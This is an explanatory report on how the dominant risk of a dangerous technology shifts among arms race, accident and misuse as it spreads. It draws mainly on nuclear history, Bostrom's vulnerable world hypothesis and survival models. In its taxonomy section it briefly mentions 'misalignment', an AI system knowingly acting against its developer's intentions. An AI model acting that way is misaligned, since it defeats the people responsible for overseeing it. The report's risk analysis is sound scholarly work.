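# How the Risks of a Technology Change as It Spreads from States to Individuals

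## What does it mean for a technology's risk category to change?

People who study dangerous technologies use risk taxonomies, which sort the dangers into kinds such as war, accident and terrorism. Writers on nuclear weapons, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) have each contributed to the idea that a technology can move from one kind of danger to another as more people get hold of it.

Nuclear weapons have raised very different fears, though the physical process behind them is the same. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other until their arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Early in that arms race, on 1 March 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of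 the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) ranks it as the worst nuclear test in American history. By April 2009 the fear had taken another form, and President Barack Obama, speaking in Prague, called a nuclear-armed terrorist group "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security", as the Arms Control Association reported.

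Who holds the bomb does not fully settle which kind of danger it is. The government that had the Bravo accident was also one of the two in the arms race. A terrorist bomb, meanwhile, is so far only hypothetical. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and experts did not believe that any non-state group had ever possessed one.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The terms for these kinds of risk come from AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) complained that analysts were classifying every harm from AI as either misuse or accident, and proposed a third perspective.

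Misuse risk is the possibility that people use a technology unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when someone fakes a video to deceive voters. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Structural risk comes from how a technology shapes its users' incentives and surroundings, even when nobody is malicious and everything works as designed. One example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war without any misuse or malfunction of the trains, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

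Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish the three by asking whose behaviour would have to change. For misuse, the change would be in the malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for an accident, in the engineer's patience, competence or caution. A structural risk barely changes when any one person behaves differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what set the snow moving. In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Dafoe added the example of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, though it is hard to name the individual or group at fault.

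On these definitions, the superpower arms race is a structural risk, Bravo is an accident and the terrorist's bomb is misuse. But one event can fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death was an accident, but it also had a structural cause in the commercial pressure on the engineers.

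This overlap affects what a "change of category" can be. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. If this is right, it makes no sense to ask what share of the total danger is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger, and whether they contributed more in 1960 than they do now.

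Later taxonomies keep the same broad categories but change some of the boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that these categories overlap. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), roughly splits the old accident category into "mistakes", where an AI system causes harm without realizing it, and "misalignment", where the system does something it knows its developer did not intend. The older categories are enough for most of the history in this report, because no technology before AI could knowingly act against its developer's intentions.

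### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom sorts dangers differently and considers only the largest. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. "By default" means under roughly present conditions, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, and Bostrom calls them "the apocalyptic residual".

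He distinguishes four ways for a civilization to be vulnerable:

- Type 1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His example is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- Type 2a: powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. In "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first survives and the other does not.
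- Type 2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, so that the people who discover it devastate civilization inadvertently. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

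A technology can be harder to use and still count as Type 1 if a single use does more harm. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

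Bostrom uses nuclear technology to illustrate three of the four types, all except 2b, by changing one or two facts about the world. For Type 1, he changes how hard a nuclear bomb is to make. In reality, it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

For Type 2a, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" imagines that large states still hold the bomb but changes how well each side can protect its weapons. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, above all missiles on submarines, and strategists widely credit these forces with making the standoff more stable. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to shoot first out of fear of the other.

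For Type 0, Bostrom imagines an atmosphere that a nuclear explosion could ignite. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, raised this possibility in 1942. Calculations indicated that it would not happen, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. But the yield calculation for the Castle Bravo test in 1954 was wrong, and in Bostrom's imagined world, "Castle Bravissimo", the ignition calculation was wrong instead.

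Bostrom admits that Castle Bravissimo is not a clean example of Type 0. If the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question, fear of a German bomb might have made them go ahead anyway. If civilization had then ended, rivalry would have caused the accident, and the case would look like Type 2a. So Bostrom reserves Type 0 for disasters caused by bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have chosen to proceed. The same explosion can belong to either type, depending on the strategic situation of the people who set it off.

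Bostrom compares possible worlds and does not trace how one technology's risks change as it spreads. He does say that vulnerabilities can open and close. The easy-nukes vulnerability opens when someone discovers the easy method, and it closes when people can afford adequate protection against the explosions or lose the ability to produce them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. But his account does not imply that the opening of a Type-1 vulnerability closes a Type-2a vulnerability.

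He comes closest to describing how a technology spreads when he discusses screening people for dangerous motives. He suggests that, for some years, only experts in a particular type of laboratory might be able to use a new and dangerous biological technique. Vetting those experts more closely would gain time before the technique becomes easy and "diffuses to a wider population".

### Diffusion and proliferation

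The spread of nuclear weapons is called proliferation, a term that usually refers to states. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, from the Federation of American Scientists, separates horizontal proliferation, in which more countries acquire the weapon, from vertical proliferation, in which countries that already have it improve their stockpiles. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarizes it, states without the weapon promise not to seek it, and states with it promise not to transfer it to other states. Terrorist groups entered the discussion later and do not fit well into this focus on states. The Federation notes that they have no territory to threaten with retaliation, so the usual form of deterrence does not work on them.

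Other writers use "proliferation" much more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses it to mean that powerful AI is accessible to a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states. Obama combined the two senses in Prague, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009), when he described a future in which "more nations and more people" possess nuclear weapons. The treaty's sense covers the spread to more nations but may not cover the spread to more people.

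Diffusion is a better term than proliferation for the spread of a capability to more actors, and to actors with fewer resources, by any route, such as a sale, a theft, a published method or a fall in price. A capability's stage of diffusion is how far it has spread. The three stages used here are a few powerful actors, many institutions, and individuals or small groups. If a tenth state built a bomb, that would be proliferation, but the bomb would still be at the first stage. If someone published a way of enriching uranium in a garage, the bomb could reach the last stage without any new state acquiring it.

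Even for nuclear weapons, it is not simple to count the holders, because a weapon that belongs to one state can be within reach of quite a few people. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the American chain of command. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

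### The three-stage sequence

This report tests the claim that a dangerous technology's main risk is an arms race between states while only a few of them hold it, an accident once many research institutions work with it, and deliberate misuse once individuals can use it. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, these are structural, accident and misuse risks, in that order. In Bostrom's terms, the first stage is Type 2a and the last is Type 1, but the middle stage has no good match, because a laboratory accident can be serious without coming near the devastation of Type 0.

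The sequence draws on several sources. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) supports its direction with the claim that new technologies tend to go first to those with the most resources, so large groups such as states and corporations usually get a new capability before small ones. For the middle stage, *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that proliferation almost always follows close behind innovation and puts destructive power in the hands of others who are likely to spend less on safety. Deterrence doesn't help with this because it discourages attacks, not accidents. The last stage rests largely on Bostrom's Type 1 and on the idea that if enough people hold a technology, someone will have even a very rare motive.

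To say that the main risk "moves" is ambiguous, and the three things it could mean call for different evidence.

- Replacement: the new danger takes the place of the old one. The evidence would be an earlier danger that actually ended, with rivals disarming or losing their reasons to race once the technology had spread. A single technology whose arms race outlived its arrival in ordinary laboratories would count against replacement as a general rule.
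- Addition: each stage brings a new danger and the old ones stay. Here the evidence would be a dated first appearance for each danger, in the predicted order, together with signs that the earlier ones persisted. Serious accidents or misuse while only a few states held the technology would count against it.
- Shifting weights: all the dangers are present from early on, and only their relative size changes. This needs some estimate of each danger at two or more dates, on a common scale.

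The Bravo accident fits poorly with a strict version of addition, since it happened while the bomb was at its first stage. Replacement also looks doubtful for the bomb. In August 2024, the American foreign-policy analyst Richard Haass argued in Project Syndicate that North Korea's growing arsenal was increasing public pressure in South Korea for a bomb of its own, so the rivalry between states had not gone away.

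The shifting-weights reading is the easiest to believe, but it is also the hardest to test. The worst outcome of the nuclear arms race never happened, so its probability can't be estimated by counting past cases, and the existing estimates vary widely. Bostrom cites one study of near misses that put the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war at less than even, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability of war was very low throughout. Depending on the estimate used, almost any later risk could count as larger or smaller than the arms race. A claim about weights also has to specify whether it compares the frequency of harm or the expected amount, because frequent small accidents and one improbable war will rank differently on the two measures.

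All three readings also assume that diffusion caused the change, but other causes can produce the same pattern. In the Prague speech, Obama said that the threat of global nuclear war had gone down while the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up, which is a claim about shifting weights. In Black Enterprise's transcript, *Obama on the Record*, he ties the rise to diffusion, pointing to a black market in nuclear secrets and materials, the spread of bomb-making technology and terrorists determined to get a weapon. But the threat of global war fell with the end of the Cold War, and terrorists' progress toward a bomb did not cause that fall. A case supports the sequence only if the capability reaches a new class of holder first and the new danger follows from that.

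## Why would wider access change the kind of risk?

Suppose two governments hold a weapon that could devastate the world, and one person in a million would use such a weapon out of sheer destructiveness. The chance that either leader is such a person is negligible. The real danger is that an ordinary leader comes to have a strong reason to attack, such as the fear that the other side will do it first. Bostrom makes this point about a nuclear first strike. A change of attitude in a few governments could therefore remove much of the danger. Bostrom says his "safe first strike" world would be a lot less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

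Any laboratory, factory or military base that handles a dangerous technology can have an accident without anyone intending harm, because equipment fails and people make mistakes. If each site has a small chance of a serious accident in a given year, the total danger depends on how careful the sites are and how many there are. Competition can make a site careless, as it did at Uber, but accidents can also happen at sites that have no rivals.

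Once a very large number of people hold the technology, rare motives start to matter. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, an extortion plot, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will include someone who does. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks their importance almost follows from the law of large numbers. Devastating civilization with easily made nuclear bombs might take hundreds of them, but each could act alone.

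Nobody has measured the size of this residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and that no threat of punishment would deter them. His closest real-world evidence is malicious hacking, in which some attackers have disabled city services for ransom and others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack maliciously.

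### The arithmetic of many holders

Wider access affects the three dangers differently, as a small calculation shows. If each of *n* holders has an independent yearly chance *p* of causing some event, the chance of at least one such event that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For rivalry, the simplest count is the number of pairs of states that could fight each other, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. All the rates below are illustrative.

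| Danger | Assumed rate | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Every pair of states could fight | 2 states: 1 pair | 9 states: 36 pairs |
| Accident | 0.2% a year at each site | 10 sites: about 2% a year | 1,000 sites: about 86% a year |
| Misuse | One in a million a year that a holder attacks successfully | 9 holders: about 0.0009% a year | 1 million holders: about 63% a year |

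The rivalry row is the crudest, because the number of pairs doesn't measure the likelihood of conflict. Several of the nine nuclear states are allies, and a single hostile pair can be more dangerous than the other 35 together.

The shifting-weights reading fits the table best. Nothing in the table falls as the number of holders rises, so the arithmetic does not support the replacement reading, in which each new danger takes the place of the last. Strict addition does not fit either, because accidents and misuse are both possible from the start. However, shifting weights can easily look like addition in a historical record. At these rates, ten sites would have one accident every 50 years, and a thousand sites would have two a year. Nine holders would produce one attack in about 110,000 years, and a million holders would produce one a year. Someone who saw only the events would see accidents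 first and attacks much later, and might conclude that misuse was a new danger.

More holders alone cannot make misuse a larger risk than accidents, which complicates the last step of the sequence. The expected numbers of accidents and attacks both grow in proportion to the number of holders, so their ratio stays the same. If the million people in the example also had accidents at the assumed rate, they would cause 2,000 accidents for every attack. For misuse to be the larger risk, either an average attack must do over 2,000 times as much harm as an average accident, or the newcomers must be more prone to attack, or less prone to accidents, than the laboratories that came before them. Such a difference in harm is plausible for some technologies, because an attacker picks the target and tries to defeat the precautions, while most accidents happen where people have prepared for them, but it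 needs separate evidence for the technology in question.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the same reasoning into a model of how long a civilization lasts. If there are *E* holders and each has a yearly chance *P* of ending the civilization, the probability that it survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. To estimate how many people might one day be able to use a civilization-ending genetic technique, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had each written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), used the equation with a one-in-a-million yearly chance per holder and got a median survival of 3.8 years for 180,000 holders and 251 years for 2,755.

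These results depend heavily on a guess at *P*. Sotos counts two holders of nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If *P* were one in a million for each, the same formula would give a median of almost 350,000 years before a nuclear catastrophe, which few historians of the Cold War would accept. The number is absurd because it treats a leader in a nuclear crisis like a random person with a rare motive, when incentives can raise *P* by several orders of magnitude if *E* is only two. Sotos calculates that for the median to be at least 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe could be no more than 0.035 per cent.

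His *P* also covers every reason for triggering the disaster, "intended or not", from hatred and mental illness to ineptitude and unsafe design. So the model may show that wider access is dangerous, but not whether the danger comes from accidents or misuse.

### Clustered events and unequal holders

The formula assumes that holders act independently, but they often won't. Bostrom expects that one attack would spread the idea everywhere, making further attacks more likely. Laboratories that share a faulty procedure could also have accidents around the same time. This clustering makes years without incidents more common and bad years worse.

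Varying *P* around its average can either shorten or lengthen a civilization's life. Sotos argues that it can only shorten it, which is right if the holders differ from one another but wrong if the uncertainty is about a rate they all share. Suppose a million people hold the technology, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking this year. The chance of at least one attack is then 63 per cent. If instead one of them is certain to attack and the others never would, the average is the same but the chance of an attack rises to 100 per cent. If everyone's chance is either zero or two in a million, and the two cases are equally likely, the average is still the same but the chance of an attack falls to about 43 per cent. Since nobody knows the true rate, a single estimate of the probability is less reliable than it looks.

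Wider access also increases risk among people who mean well. If many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, the chance that at least one of them takes an unwise step approaches certainty as their number grows. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. His example is publishing a nuclear weapon design. Someone might do so in the sincere belief that openness helps, and so increase the number of holders. Growth in that number also shortens the survival times above. In Sotos's model, a median of 600 years with a constant number of holders drops to about 190 if the number grows by 1 per cent a year.

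The three-stage sequence depends most on its assumption about skill. Sotos counts people as holders only if they can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, so having read about one is not enough. This is why his nuclear count stays at two even though bomb designs are comparatively well known.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot. It models an attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The paper finds that if an attack happened, the likely perpetrator would still be a powerful actor. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake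 strong ones as the likely source.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a state succeeds at each step of an attack 90 per cent of the time and an amateur 10 per cent of the time, and that one state and 10,000 amateurs each try once. If the attack takes six steps, the state has a 53 per cent chance of success, and the amateurs together can expect 0.01 successes. With four steps, the state's chance is 66 per cent and the amateurs can expect one success. With two steps, the state's chance is 81 per cent and the amateurs can expect a hundred. The amateurs' expected successes rise without any change in their number or skill, because the attack has fewer steps. Someone could remove steps by, for example, selling as a service what used to take years of practice.

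Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits who can succeed more than any other. A technology can therefore stay out of reach even if nine of its ten steps become easier. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy names three obstacles to turning biology into a weapon: a cultural prohibition, the difficulties that beginners face, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people traditionally learn through something like an apprenticeship. Written instructions may help a beginner without supplying that skill.

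The risk therefore moves to individuals when the hardest remaining step becomes easy enough for them, which may happen long after the information is published, or never. "Wider access" has to mean that more people can carry out that step, not just that more people have the information.

### Ease and destructiveness

A technology's danger also depends on how much harm one success does. Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. He illustrates this trade-off between ease and harm with two scenarios involving his five-person team. In "moderately easy nukes", the team can build a bomb, and a well-funded group like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001 would have been a much greater threat than it was. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team can make a pathogen, and a single success is enough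 to cause extreme harm. Bostrom notes that both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons.

In the illustrative case, a million holders produce one successful attack a year on average. If one success ends civilization, the chance of surviving three years is about 5 per cent. If ending civilization takes a hundred destroyed cities, the same people would need about a century, and survivors of the first attack would surely respond. They could restrict materials, watch likely attackers or build defences. Assuming constant defences is therefore much too pessimistic for the bomb, but it may be close to right for a pathogen that leaves no time to learn from the first attack.

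Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends both on its own properties and on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. The same pathogen could therefore be a disaster in one period and a minor problem in another. Sotos accepts that good defences would sharply reduce the number of people able to end civilization, but he doubts they would arrive in time. Unless people can be vaccinated beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. An attacker could then switch to an agent that needs a different remedy.

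Destructiveness also affects how much it helps to reduce the number of dangerous people. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how destructive a future invention will be, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If an average person could kill at least a million people, the figure might just as well be ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the residual makes a decisive difference only if the number of attackers needed lies between the old total and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and the range from a million deaths to everyone alive covers nearly four orders, so the number needed would fall in the gap about 8 per cent of the time, in line with his estimate.

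The same reasoning applies to the number of holders. Under this much uncertainty, halving that number would reduce the risk only a little, while keeping a technology among a thousand people instead of a million could reduce it a great deal.

The choice of endpoint also matters. Sotos built on a 2013 model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. Cooper found that the population would take a mean of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000. Taken at face value, however, these numbers imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, which would end civilization almost at once. For most of the 8,000 years, presumably only a small population would remain, with too few people for attacks to be common.

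### Is destructive power passing to individuals?

The fear that individuals will gain the destructive power of states is older than Bostrom's paper. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave it an influential form in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale programmes. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, making possible what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, and Joy thought it lucky that he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy expected both "accidents and abuses"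 to come within the reach of small groups, so he was not predicting that misuse would displace accidents.

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book on this theme, *Our Final Century* (2003). Wittes and Blum (2015) extended it to law in *The Future of Violence*, arguing that states which can no longer protect people from such harm will lose their legitimacy. They write that giving dramatic new abilities to humanity in general "creates the certainty" that some individuals will use them for evil. A review, also titled *The Future of Violence*, grants that this is undoubtedly true "as a literal matter", since almost every technology empowers someone. The hard question is therefore how much harm such individuals can do. Wittes and Blum at least look beyond attackers, with separate chapters on the distribution of offensive capability, of vulnerability and of defence.

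The philosopher Toby Ord made the argument about numbers most directly in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He said that as biological technology becomes more accessible, the pool of people that might include someone with omnicidal tendencies grows thousands or millions of times larger. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023), an essay critical of Ord's treatment of biological risk, opens with this passage. The inference is sound if newcomers are as able as the experts and as likely to have omnicidal tendencies. The model of attacks as chains of steps gives a reason to doubt the first condition, and there is little data on the second.

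The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he notes that many people in technology claim this about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of them. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, the co-author of the chain model, had looked for a trend in 2018. He plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

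This is a serious objection to anyone who says that the shift to individuals has already happened. It is weaker against the claim that it could happen, because past casualty figures may give no sign of a new destructive technique. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he was an explosives expert and had taught physics and chemistry. Still, people can defend any prediction against the evidence by appealing to unknown inventions. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable, and Bostrom himself leaves open which kind of world this is. The question is easier to answer for a technology that already exists, because one can ask which step is the hardest, who can now manage it, and whether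 anyone who gained that ability used it.

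## Did nuclear weapons follow the sequence?

Since 1945, the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon has been getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. As far as anyone knows, only states have done it. The nuclear record is therefore a good test of only the early part of the three-stage sequence, because nuclear weapons have never reached the last stage.

### The arms race

The United States had the bomb to itself for four years, less time than its own analysts expected. An intelligence report from August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb (Yusuf, *Predicting Proliferation*, 2009). The Soviet Union tested one five days after the report went out.

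After that, American estimates mostly overstated Soviet capabilities. In 1957 intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Yusuf argues that such forecasts gave American officials a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required. This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because officials could believe they were catching up when they were pulling ahead.

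*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated as new estimates come in) estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* gives the same total. Nine states now hold these weapons, but the United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of them.

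Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. The spread of the bomb to other countries did not cause it. The rivalry also continues. Kristensen and colleagues find that the worldwide total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, while the number available for military use is rising again. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and the United Kingdom seem to be adding to their stockpiles, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, has expired.

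### Forecasts and outcomes

For most of this period, governments expected far more than nine nuclear states. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, quotes a 1957 American intelligence estimate. The National Security Archive (2025) describes President John F. Kennedy's warning at a 1963 press conference. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes what the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

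| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, with Swedish weapons likely in about 1961 | None of these three built one |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Possibly 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Seven in 1975, counting Israel's undeclared arsenal and India's single test |
| CIA, after India's 1974 test | Ten more nations with the potential and the incentive | Three more: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |

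The number of states with nuclear weapons has also fallen at times. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The three-stage sequence does not account for such reversals.

Yusuf finds that forecasters were consistently too pessimistic about how many countries would get the bomb, and that independent experts were worse than the intelligence agencies. In the early years, forecasters paid too much attention to which countries had the technology and too little to which ones wanted the weapon. They were better at identifying which countries might build a bomb, since every country that eventually did had been on their lists of suspects.

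The forecasts may have been wrong partly because they prompted governments to act. Alarm after the Indian test led the superpowers to put pressure on their allies and led exporting countries to tighten their controls, so the failed forecasts don't prove that the danger was imaginary.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Much of the pessimism rested on the belief that bomb design would not stay secret. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, where the United States designed many of its nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out whether a country with modest resources could design a credible weapon using only published information. Analysts called the next country to get the bomb the "Nth country", because nobody knew which it would be or how many would follow.

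According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. Their design had to produce a "militarily significant" explosion. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

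The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They "tested" the design on paper in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two kinds of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

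Livermore called the experiment a success. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited its report, told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

Outsiders cannot check this because the Department of Energy still withholds the main conclusions, the list of publications the physicists used, most of the design and the technical appendices. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined the few sentences that survive from the laboratory's own critique. The reviewers wrote that their detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Documents released since then provide some evidence against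 his view, because Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and the State Department described the design as workable in a notice, but the evidence behind both statements is still secret.

Even a complete success would not show that anyone can design a bomb. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, who testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

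The costs help explain why design knowledge spread and weapons did not. Three young men designed the bomb, but the Nth country would need plants to make the plutonium. By the experiment's estimate, these would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, at the prices of the time, and need several hundred staff. The country would also need people with the practical skill to turn drawings into a device. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

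In the model of an attack as a chain of steps, the experiment showed that one step, designing the bomb, had become fairly easy for well-trained people. Obtaining the fissile material, the hardest step, remained as hard as before. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, that step has disappeared. Decades after the experiment, Selden said that a terrorist group could build a bomb, but only "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

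### Why so few states built the bomb

The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a good explanation for why no private group has a bomb, but a much weaker one for why Sweden and Japan don't. Wealthy countries with nuclear industries could have paid for the plants needed to produce it. Potter notes that most countries with civil nuclear programmes seriously considered military ones, and that the great majority of those that started weapons work abandoned it before it produced anything.

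One common explanation is that allies of a nuclear power don't need their own weapons. Bunk describes an explicit bargain in which countries gave up nuclear ambitions in return for protection by NATO or the Soviet Union. Potter is less sure, citing the political scientist Etel Solingen, who found that Japanese interest in the bomb did not rise and fall with the perceived reliability of the American guarantee. Soviet and American commitments also failed to make North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan renounce nuclear weapons, while Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their ambitions for reasons unrelated to a guarantee.

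The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is hard to isolate because countries chose whether to join. One statistical study that Potter reviews found that countries with little to fear from their neighbours, or little ability to build a bomb, signed relatively quickly. One would expect little proliferation among such countries even if the treaty did nothing. Another study found that membership made countries only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the treaty offset this benefit by spreading civil nuclear technology. A third found that signing did not stop countries from starting weapons programmes but made them less likely to finish. Potter's own research on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gives the treaty a secondary role.

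In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans puts more weight on demand. He argues that few leaders want nuclear weapons because they are too destructive and indiscriminate for almost any military purpose. He also offers an explanation of why those who do want them so often fail to build them. Of the 17 states that made a firm commitment to build a bomb, the first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better, since much of the science was public by then.

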